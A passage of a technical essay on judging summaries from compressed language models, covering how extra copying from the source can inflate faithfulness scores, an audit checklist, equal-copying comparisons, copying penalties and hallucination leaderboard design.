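Under heavy pruning, judges and people mostly agreed, since the faults were often obvious. Under moderate pruning, they agreed on whether a single summary was faithful but not on which of two summaries was better. Developers most need a reliable comparison at moderate levels, because few people would deploy an obviously broken model.

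The groups are too small to support precise conclusions. Kappa is also unstable when nearly every case gets the same answer. If seven of eight summaries are faithful, one disagreement can bring kappa close to zero. This may have happened with the absolute verdicts under light pruning. The low agreement between people on relative verdicts suggests that many of these summaries were hard to tell apart.

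### Other kinds of compression

Most evidence on other methods covers only one or two steps in the chain. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Performance on XSum stayed largely stable, but removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on mathematics and coding. After losing seven layers, one version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.1% of a set of mathematical word problems, down from 89.4%.

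A stable summarisation score after compression fits the idea that a source document can make up for lost abilities, but it doesn't show that the model copied. Summarising a short news article may need fewer steps of reasoning than other tasks. Copying should also help less on XSum if the score depends on its reference summaries, because those reuse so little of the article's wording. In any case, a stable summarisation score is weak evidence that a compressed model can still do other tasks.

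Quantisation also made little difference in the most relevant tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues stored the half-pruned Qwen3.6's weights in 4 bits and repeated the biomedical tests. The absolute hallucination rate went from 1.5% to 1.7% on the medical trials and from 12.1% to 12.5% on Multi-XScience. Judges still preferred its summaries for closeness in meaning 56% of the time. On news, however, the absolute hallucination rate rose from 3.1% to 7.8%.

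The clearest suggestion that a smaller model scores higher because it copies phrases from its source comes from a distilled model. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) report in *SAUCE* that a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for faithfulness than the full model but conveyed less of the important content. They suggest that the smaller model quotes its source more. The models summarised telephone conversations. To score each summary, GPT-4o extracted facts from it and an entailment model looked for support for those facts in the transcript.

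That pipeline uses an entailment model rather than a prompted judge, and the model is lenient. When Sung and colleagues tested it on a dataset of statements about whole conversations, it accepted 92% of the supported statements but rejected only 40% of the unsupported ones. Some of the dataset's labels are doubtful, which accounts for part of this. But the model also wrongly accepted the claim that speaker A acts in a television series when A had said that "he" does. A summary that copies words from the source but applies them to the wrong person could pass in the same way.

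Wang and colleagues' small BART models are another example of a score rising with copying. They copied much more than the nine large models they were trained to imitate. On human-written references for 54 CNN/Daily Mail articles, the version trained with Wang and colleagues' own ranking method scored 20.5 on ROUGE for word pairs, while the large models averaged 17.3. BLEURT, a trained metric that compares meaning, reversed the order, with 51.7 for the small model and 54.5 for the large ones.

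While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for each token of the source in a key-value cache. Cache compression discards some of these results to save memory. The model's weights stay intact, but it loses access to part of the source, so the proposed chain doesn't obviously apply. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) discarded cache entries from one layer at a time. Pruning the most sensitive layers led to shorter or incomplete summaries and lower ROUGE scores. Across layers, the correlation between ROUGE and a measure of how much the model wrote ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. Shorter summaries thus scored worse here, whereas they had scored better on the relative question about unsupported content.

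*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) contains the most direct statement that a prompted judge rewards copying, although the model in question had not been compressed. The untrained base model often closely followed the first paragraph of its sources, and the paper says that the judge appeared to favour this, probably because the resulting summaries were smoother and more coherent. This is an observation about outputs and was not tested in a controlled experiment. The same judge consistently preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning to the base model, so any preference for copying was not strong enough to decide every comparison.

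None of these papers takes all three steps of compressing a model, measuring its copying and having a prompted judge compare its summaries with the original model's. A developer can do so for a particular model, and most of the work requires few resources.

### An audit of a surprising score

The checks below apply when a compressed model's summaries score at least as well as the original model's. Both models should receive the same documents and prompts. The checks should be run in order because the earlier results affect how to interpret the later ones.

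The first thing to check is the length of the summaries. It helps to look at the whole distribution, because the average can hide a mixture of empty and endless outputs. When Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned OPT-IML 30B with Wanda, its BERTScore on the medical trials fell from 83.1 to 70.6, compared with a usual change of a point or two, yet its ROUGE score for single words rose and all three faithfulness metrics improved. Some of the outputs may have been empty or unreadable. If the compressed model's summaries are noticeably shorter or longer than the original's, the developer should generate new ones to a common length before going further.

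The next check is for copying, as measured by density and the longest copied run. If both are about the same as for the original model, copying is unlikely to explain a change in the score. If they have risen, the models need to be compared at equal levels of copying before anyone treats the score as evidence of quality.

Repetition is also quick to measure, for example as the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once in a summary. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) notes that pruning more than about 30% of a model typically makes its text degenerate noticeably. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer from Mistral 7B, the model gave valid responses but then kept rambling, with no drop in its task scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the ratio of different words to total words, but this ratio also falls as a text gets longer, so it works best on summaries of equal length. A phrase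 that recurs in a summary may also recur in the source, so it helps to check both.

Omission needs a separate test because a summary can stay faithful while losing most of its content. When Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise conversations with transcription and translation errors, its summaries became more generic and conveyed nearly half as many of the important facts, but their faithfulness score stayed above 90%. *LexLattice* has a useful scoring method in which a judge marks each point in a reference as covered, partly covered or missing, with half a mark for partial coverage. For an audit, the list of points should come from the source, since a list based on the original model's summary would treat that model's choices as correct.

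The judge also needs the source to check for unsupported claims. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a judge compared 100-word summaries of document groups with longer summaries totalling 450 to 600 words. It often counted details missing from the short summaries as unsupported claims. One model's score for avoiding hallucination fell from 9.98 out of 10 on single documents to 4.00 on groups, though fabrication was not the main cause. This error would make a shorter summary look less faithful, the reverse of what happened on Multi-XScience.

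The developer needs both absolute and relative verdicts. An absolute verdict shows whether errors have become more common, while a relative one can detect differences too small to change a summary from a pass to a fail. The relative question should allow the answer "neither". If the two kinds of verdict disagree, as they did for the heavily pruned Qwen3.6, the absolute one deserves more weight in judging errors.

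More than one judge should give these verdicts. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two judges checked 1,000 summaries by a distilled model. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. A human check indicated that GPT-5.2 was too lenient.

Finally, people should read some of the summaries beside the sources, without knowing which model wrote which. They can answer the same four questions as in the 2023 study, with ties allowed. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often each model does better, and a few extra cases where the judges disagreed help explain why. A hundred pairs were enough to show that the pruned Llama-2 7B invented less and omitted more, but not to settle which model's summaries were closer in meaning to the source. Detecting smaller differences may take several hundred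 pairs.

Each explanation for a good score predicts a different pattern across these checks:

| Explanation | Length | Copying | Repetition | Omission | Absolute error rate | Relative verdict | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summaries really are better | Similar | Similar | Similar or lower | Similar or lower | Lower | Favours the compressed model | Agree |
| Copying prevents errors | Similar | Higher | Similar or higher | Often higher | Lower | Favours it on faithfulness | Find fewer errors, but may miss content |
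| The judge likes copied wording | Similar | Higher | Similar | Similar | Unchanged on a careful check | Favours the compressed model | See no improvement |
| The summaries are shorter | Lower | Either way | Similar | Higher | Similar or higher | Favours it on unsupported content | Find less content |
| Repetition hides lost content | Often higher | Either way | Higher | Higher | Similar or higher | Mixed, and worse on repetition | Notice the repetition |
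| Nothing has changed | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar | Varies with the judge, order or sample | See no difference |

The pruned Llama-2 7B fits the second row fairly well, and Qwen3.6 with 75% of its experts removed fits the fourth. A case can also combine several rows. For example, a model might copy more and write less, so its density could stay the same or fall. Generating the summaries again at a common length would separate the two effects, and the developer could then repeat the other checks on the new summaries.

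## Correcting a comparison for copying

When a compressed model copies more than its original and also scores higher, the copying alone may explain the gain. A developer can check this by comparing its summaries with ones from an uncompressed model that copy just as much. Researchers developed this kind of comparison around 2021 for summaries that people had checked, and it needs few changes to work with scores from a language model judge.

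### A curve of control systems

Several methods had made summaries more faithful, but their evaluations had not accounted for copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) checked whether these methods had only taught models to copy more.

Ladhak and colleagues used two datasets with very short summaries. In Gigaword, a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news story. In WikiHow, it condenses a paragraph of instructions into one sentence. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries and trained a separate BART model on each group. These control systems learned to copy to different degrees but used no method for improving faithfulness. A fifth BART model, the baseline, was trained on all the examples. Three crowdworkers then judged each system's summaries of 200 articles, and a system's faithfulness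 score is the average share of crowdworkers who judged its summaries faithful.

On Gigaword, coverage rose from 50% for the control system that copied least to 87% for the one that copied most, and faithfulness rose from 72% to 89%. Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four control systems gives a curve that shows how much faithfulness copying alone can achieve. A new method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve at its level of coverage.

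They tested two published methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts badly, and DAE trains only on words that an automatic checker accepts as factual. The table gives the Gigaword results, with the curve read off along straight lines between neighbouring control systems:

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
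| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector (described below) | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Both published methods beat the baseline by three or four points, but neither beat the control, an ordinary BART model with the same coverage. On WikiHow, DAE scored slightly above the control curve and Loss Truncation scored below it. With 200 articles, chance typically moves a score by about two points, so the small shortfalls on Gigaword don't show that the methods were worse than the controls.

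Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying, but their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. The curve rises by only 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and that of Loss Truncation, while faithfulness rose by 3.8. The baseline lay below the curve, and most of the gain came from moving up to it. Copying therefore doesn't account for the whole gain, but a developer could have got about the same result by training on more extractive examples, which is a good reason not to credit the method with better rewording.

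The selector is their own method. Each of the four control systems summarises the article, a checker trained on the human judgements scores the summaries, and the selector picks the one that copies least among those that pass. The selected summaries were slightly more faithful than the baseline's and copied much less. When human judgements replaced the checker, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of 64%. So for most articles at least one of the four systems had written a faithful summary, and often it was not the one that copied most.

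The groups in the WikiHow curve differ in summary length, a flaw that anyone building a similar curve should avoid. Reference summaries averaged 5.5 words in the most extractive group and 7.6 in the least extractive, so some of the apparent benefit of copying may come from length. The Gigaword groups were almost equal in length.

### Changing how much one model copies

Dreyer and colleagues needed no separate control systems, because they changed how much a trained model copies while it is writing. Their constraint multiplies the probability of a possible summary by a discount for each copied fragment. For a fragment of |f| words, the discount is

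λ = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

where *h* is the fragment length at which the discount equals one half. With *h* set to 4, a four-word fragment halves the summary's probability, and two such fragments cut it to a quarter. One eight-word fragment cuts it to a sixteenth, although it copies the same number of words. The model can still copy a long phrase, but only if it strongly prefers that phrase to the alternatives. Dividing by λ instead of multiplying rewards copying.

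They applied 17 combinations of model and constraint to 600 inputs each, which gave 10,200 summaries. Three people judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. A second collection has 4,200 summaries, 600 from each of five models on CNN/Daily Mail and two on XSum. For the BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, rewording steadily reduced accuracy (a higher MINT score means less copying):

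| Constraint | MINT | Sentences judged factual | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 66.5 |
| None | 17.6% | 91.2% | 66.7 |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 72.5 |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 74.7 |

Dreyer and colleagues fitted a trend line to these results for each model and read off its factuality at a MINT score of 50%. Without constraints, the CNN/Daily Mail model was 46 points more factual than the XSum model (91.2% to 45.3%). At equal levels of copying, the gap was 28 points (84.4% to 56.7%). Differences in copying therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the original gap.

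The other was the adjusted score in the last column, a weighted average of factuality *F* and MINT score *A*:

adjusted score = (2F + A) / 3

The adjusted score gives factuality twice the weight of MINT, so a system that loses one point of factuality must gain two points on MINT to keep the same score. The adjustment can change a ranking. An older model that copies heavily had the highest factuality on CNN/Daily Mail, 92.5% against BART's 91.2%, but its MINT score was only 5.5%. After adjustment, BART leads by 66.4 to 63.5.

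This average is easy to compute for any system, but it does not compare systems at equal copying, and it rewards new wording for its own sake. In the table, the strong penalty gets the best adjusted score even though nearly a quarter of the sentences are wrong, compared with about one in eleven when there is no constraint. Few people who depend on a summary would accept that many more errors in exchange for new wording. Comparing two models' scores at the same level of copying avoids the problem, because neither model gets credit for the wording itself.

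### The same comparison with current models

A developer with a compressed model can use the original model as a control, and only needs to make it copy more from the source.

If the weights are available, the developer can do this while the model writes. *BLooP* adds a fixed bonus to the score of any token that would complete a word pair from the source. The bonus was 3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 for Gemma 2 9B, and it changed the model's choice at roughly 7% to 15% of steps. Varying the bonus should give summaries at several levels of copying. (The method's own gain in faithfulness, nine wins to four losses over 50 articles, needs this kind of control too, because copying rose at the same time.)

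For other models, the developer can change the prompt. One prompt in *One Arrow, Many Targets* (2024) asks for a summary that is "normal in extractiveness" and defines extractiveness as the degree of exact copying from the source. Such a request may not produce the intended amount of copying. In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) asked models for summaries with a coverage, or share of copied words, of 85%, 90% or 100%, and allowed up to 20 attempts to come within 5 points of the target. GPT-4o failed for 39% of news articles and 77% of meeting transcripts. The failure rates fell to 0% and 17% when the prompt explained how to calculate coverage and told the model to explain its mistake before trying again. With that prompt, GPT-4o needed about three attempts on average to reach the target for news articles.

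Today's models probably follow such requests better, but two of the difficulties remain relevant. Ryu and colleagues found it hard to control copying and length together, because correcting one tended to disrupt the other. They also targeted coverage, which is a poor measure of long copied passages. It is therefore safer to write several prompts, ranging from "use your own words" to "build the summary from the source's sentences", and measure the density and length of the resulting summaries with a program. The prompts should also ask the model not to put quotation marks around copied text, since a judge might react to them.

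Suppose a developer scores both models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| Summaries | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, usual prompt | 3 | 4.2 |
| Compressed, usual prompt | 9 | 4.4 |
| Original, told to quote | 9 | 4.6 |

With the usual prompt, the compressed model appears 0.2 points better than the original. But telling the original to quote the source raises its score by 0.4 without changing its weights. Compared at a density of 9, the compressed model is 0.2 points worse. The apparent gain of 0.2 combines a gain of 0.4 from copying with a loss of 0.2 from everything else that compression changed.

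The original is unlikely to have a density of exactly 9. If it scores 4.5 at a density of 7 and 4.7 at 11, a straight line between them gives 4.6 at 9. The score may not rise evenly with density, so the two points should be fairly close to the target. The comparison also needs enough documents. If the difference between the two models' scores for the same document has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over 200 documents has a standard error of 0.07, and a deficit of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance. With 50 documents the standard error is 0.14, and the same deficit could easily be chance.

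This comparison works even if the developer doesn't know whether the judge favours copied text. The 0.4 points may reflect fewer errors, a bias towards familiar wording or both, and they apply to both models at that density. Human readers would have to check the summaries to establish how much of the 0.4 is deserved.

Telling the compressed model to use its own words is also useful. If its score at a density of 3 is 3.6, it trails the original by 0.6 points at that density and by only 0.2 when both copy. That would suggest that compression damaged its ability to rephrase more than its ability to choose content. The developer could draw a similar conclusion if the model cannot get down to a density of 3 however clearly the prompt asks. Giving every prompt to both models produces two complete curves, which are more informative than a comparison at one point, and ensures that any unusual instruction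 goes to both models.

### Matching and regression

Some developers have only the models' existing summaries, perhaps because the original model is no longer available. They can still look among these for summaries that happen to copy from the source to the same degree.

Matching means pairing each summary from the compressed model with one from the original that has a similar density and length, ideally for the same document. The method is simple and can be checked by reading the pairs, but it is hard to find enough of them. If the original's usual density is 3 and the compressed model's is 9, only unusual documents will produce a match, such as short notices that already read like summaries. The result may be correct for those documents but not for the rest. If it is still possible to generate several summaries of each document, doing so gives more pairs to choose from.

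Regression uses all the summaries at once. It fits an equation such as

score = a + b × compressed + c × density + d × length

where "compressed" is 1 for the compressed model's summaries and 0 for the original's. The coefficient *c* estimates how much the score rises with each unit of density, and *b* is the difference between the models at equal density and length.

In the invented example, the instruction to quote raised the score by 0.4 over 6 units of density, so *c* is about 0.067. If the lengths are equal, *b* is 0.2 − 6 × 0.067, or −0.2, the same answer as before. But a regression on ordinary summaries estimates *c* from the differences in copying already present in them. If both models copy more when an article is difficult, and difficult articles also get lower scores, the regression will underestimate how much copying raises the score. If it estimates *c* as 0.02, *b* becomes 0.2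 − 0.12 = +0.08, and the compressed model seems slightly better.

Adding a separate term for each document removes the effect of its overall difficulty, though this works best with several summaries per model. The fitted equation can also give an answer where there is no data. If the original's densities run from 1 to 5 and the compressed model's from 7 to 12, the software will still calculate *b*, but its value depends entirely on the assumption that the straight line continues across the gap. Prompting is more reliable because it directly changes how much a model copies on the same documents.

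### When the adjustment misleads

Compression may itself cause the increase in copying. Comparing the models at equal copying removes that part of the effect, which is right only for some purposes. Someone who will deploy the compressed model with its usual prompt needs to know how good its summaries will be, copying included, and the unadjusted scores measure this if the judge is sound. The adjusted comparison helps show whether the model can still do what the original could, which is particularly useful if it will later summarise documents with no convenient sentences to copy.

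The adjustment can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the compressed model summarises drug trials and its copying halves the number of wrong doses. Patients are safer even though the improvement comes from copying, and a report that gave only the adjusted deficit of 0.2 would leave this out. However, the original model can provide the same benefit if its prompt tells it to quote. If accuracy is the only concern, this is the best of the three options in the example, and the case for the compressed model depends on its lower cost.

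Comparing summaries with equal copying does not correct for a judge that misses errors in copied text. For example, the invented Judge C took off only 0.4 points for an error in a copied summary. If 5% of the original model's copied summaries and 30% of the compressed model's contain an error, Judge C will score the models only 0.1 points apart, while Judge A, which takes off 2.5 points, will score them 0.6 apart. Both comparisons are at the same density, but only Judge A's gives a reasonable idea of the damage from compression. It therefore makes sense to test the judge before adjusting its scores.

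Besides changing the wording, the instruction to quote might lead the original model to pick sentences that are easy to copy rather than important ones, or to leave pronouns unexplained. The original's score at a density of 9 would then be too low, and the compressed model would look better than it should. Reading a few dozen of the quoted summaries is usually enough to notice these problems.

If the compressed model copies whole paragraphs and no reasonable prompt makes the original do so, no fair comparison exists. The developer can then report each model's score and density and say that the models do not overlap in density.

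### What to ask the judge

Since a single overall score can hide opposite effects of copying, it helps to keep at least faithfulness, omission and condensation apart.

The judge can check for omission by marking which key facts from the source are missing. Condensation is harder to judge because a model asked whether a summary "condenses well" may look only for new wording. Counting key facts per 100 words avoids this problem. The two pool summaries each convey three of the five key facts in 24 words, or 12.5 per 100 words. The whole 62-word source conveys all five, or 8.1 per 100 words. This measure distinguishes a summary from a copy of the whole source, and it gives the copied and reworded summaries the same score, as it should. Testing whether a model can merge points still requires documents whose key facts are spread over several passages.

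The prompt can also contain an explicit rule about quotation, for example:

> Reusing the source's words is neither a merit nor a fault. Accept a paraphrase if it means the same as the source. If the summary copies sentences, check that they still mean what they did in the source when read together.

The last sentence is meant for cases like the Harwick College summary. The rule may not work as intended, because mentioning copying could make a judge pay more attention to it. A developer should therefore run the four-cell test of copied and reworded summaries both with and without the rule.

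Recent evidence on separating the criteria is mixed. When Zarei and colleagues replaced one overall preference with separate verdicts on four criteria and changed nothing else, judges became less consistent in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. In the worst case, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries rose from 46% to 82%. Adding the tie option and the written analysis reversed the loss of consistency in most combinations, but the typical rate of inconsistency was still 43% for informativeness, compared with 15% for faithfulness and 4% for fluency. Informativeness is the criterion closest to omission, so its high rate is a good reason to check omissions against a list of facts. The experiment had no quotation rule and no human ratings, so it shows which instructions make a judge more consistent but not whether the verdicts are correct.

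It is less clear whether each criterion still needs its own prompt to stop one score from influencing the next, as seemed to happen with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used newer judges that scored six summaries on four criteria in a single prompt, and the judges' preferences still differed between criteria.

Examples may help a judge more than rules do. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called FaithJudge, which receives other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, before it assesses a new one. On a deliberately difficult set of summaries, the model o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 84% with these examples. Its best result without them was 69%. A developer could include examples of faithful rewordings and misleading copies,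 though Tamber and colleagues did not test that mix. The method requires people to annotate several summaries of every article in the test.

### Penalties for copying

A penalty seems simpler. The evaluator subtracts an amount from the score for each unit of density and ranks the systems by the result.

The size of the penalty then decides the result. In the invented example, the compressed model scores 0.2 points more and has 6 more units of density. A penalty of 0.02 per unit leaves it ahead, 4.22 to 4.14. A penalty of 0.05 puts the original ahead, 4.05 to 3.95. The order changes at about 0.033, and we can't tell from the summaries whether the right penalty is above or below that figure. Comparing the models at equal copying avoids this choice because it measures how much the original gains by copying.

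A penalty also changes what developers aim for when they choose or train models by the penalised score. A model can then raise its score by replacing words that were fine, and each replacement risks an error. For example, in the results from Dreyer and colleagues, the adjusted score rose by 8 points while the share of factual sentences fell from 91% to 77%. A model can also satisfy a penalty on density by lightly editing copied text without condensing anything.

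Their results also support a mild constraint on copying. The weaker constraint cut the density of BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 15.4 to 4.6 and left their similarity to the reference summaries about the same. When asked about informativeness and coherence, human readers preferred the constrained summaries, but factuality fell by four points. On XSum, where the model already reworded heavily, readers preferred the summaries without the constraint. Reducing copying can therefore improve summaries that copy a lot, with some loss of accuracy, but is more likely to harm summaries that copy little.

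A penalty for copying could also count the same weakness twice if the judge has already lowered the score for disconnected sentences, as the small judges tested by Tapwal and colleagues may have done.

If users need new wording, as when a hospital rewrites trial reports for patients, it is better to make that a separate requirement. The evaluator can set a minimum standard for faithfulness and omission, then prefer the summary that copies least among those that meet it, so that original wording cannot make up for an error. The selector built by Ladhak and colleagues works this way for faithfulness. If nobody needs new wording, reporting density beside the score is enough.

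### How leaderboards treat a system that copies

Vectara's public *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks models on their summaries. In the version from August 2025, a specialised checking model decided whether each summary contained unsupported content. The documents were short and came mainly from CNN/Daily Mail. Vectara answered "Absolutely" to a question on the page about whether a system that only copied from the source would get a perfect score. It explained that the leaderboard measures factual consistency, not summary quality, and recommended against using the result on its own.

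This answer is frank but slightly too generous to copying, since copied sentences can still mislead. The checking model may or may not detect this.

Vectara introduced a harder version of the leaderboard just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. It has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts models to use only the information in the passage, keep its tone and never exceed 20% of its length. For each model, the leaderboard reports the share of summaries with unsupported content, the share of articles summarised and the average summary length.

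The length limit rules out copying the whole document, but a model could copy the first fifth of each article and still comply. The other columns show refusals and very short answers, but none of the listed measures covers copying. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues use for another leaderboard, also assesses only unsupported content.

This makes some of the results hard to interpret. In the launch results of the harder version, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of unsupported content, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. The published figures fit two explanations. The more capable models may have added more inferences or background knowledge, which the prompt forbids. The small model may also have stayed closer to the source's wording.

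Two easy additions to a leaderboard could help readers tell accurate summarising from copying. A density column would show whether the models with the lowest error rates also copy the most. A row for a simple program that outputs the first fifth of each article would show how good a score is possible without any ability to summarise.
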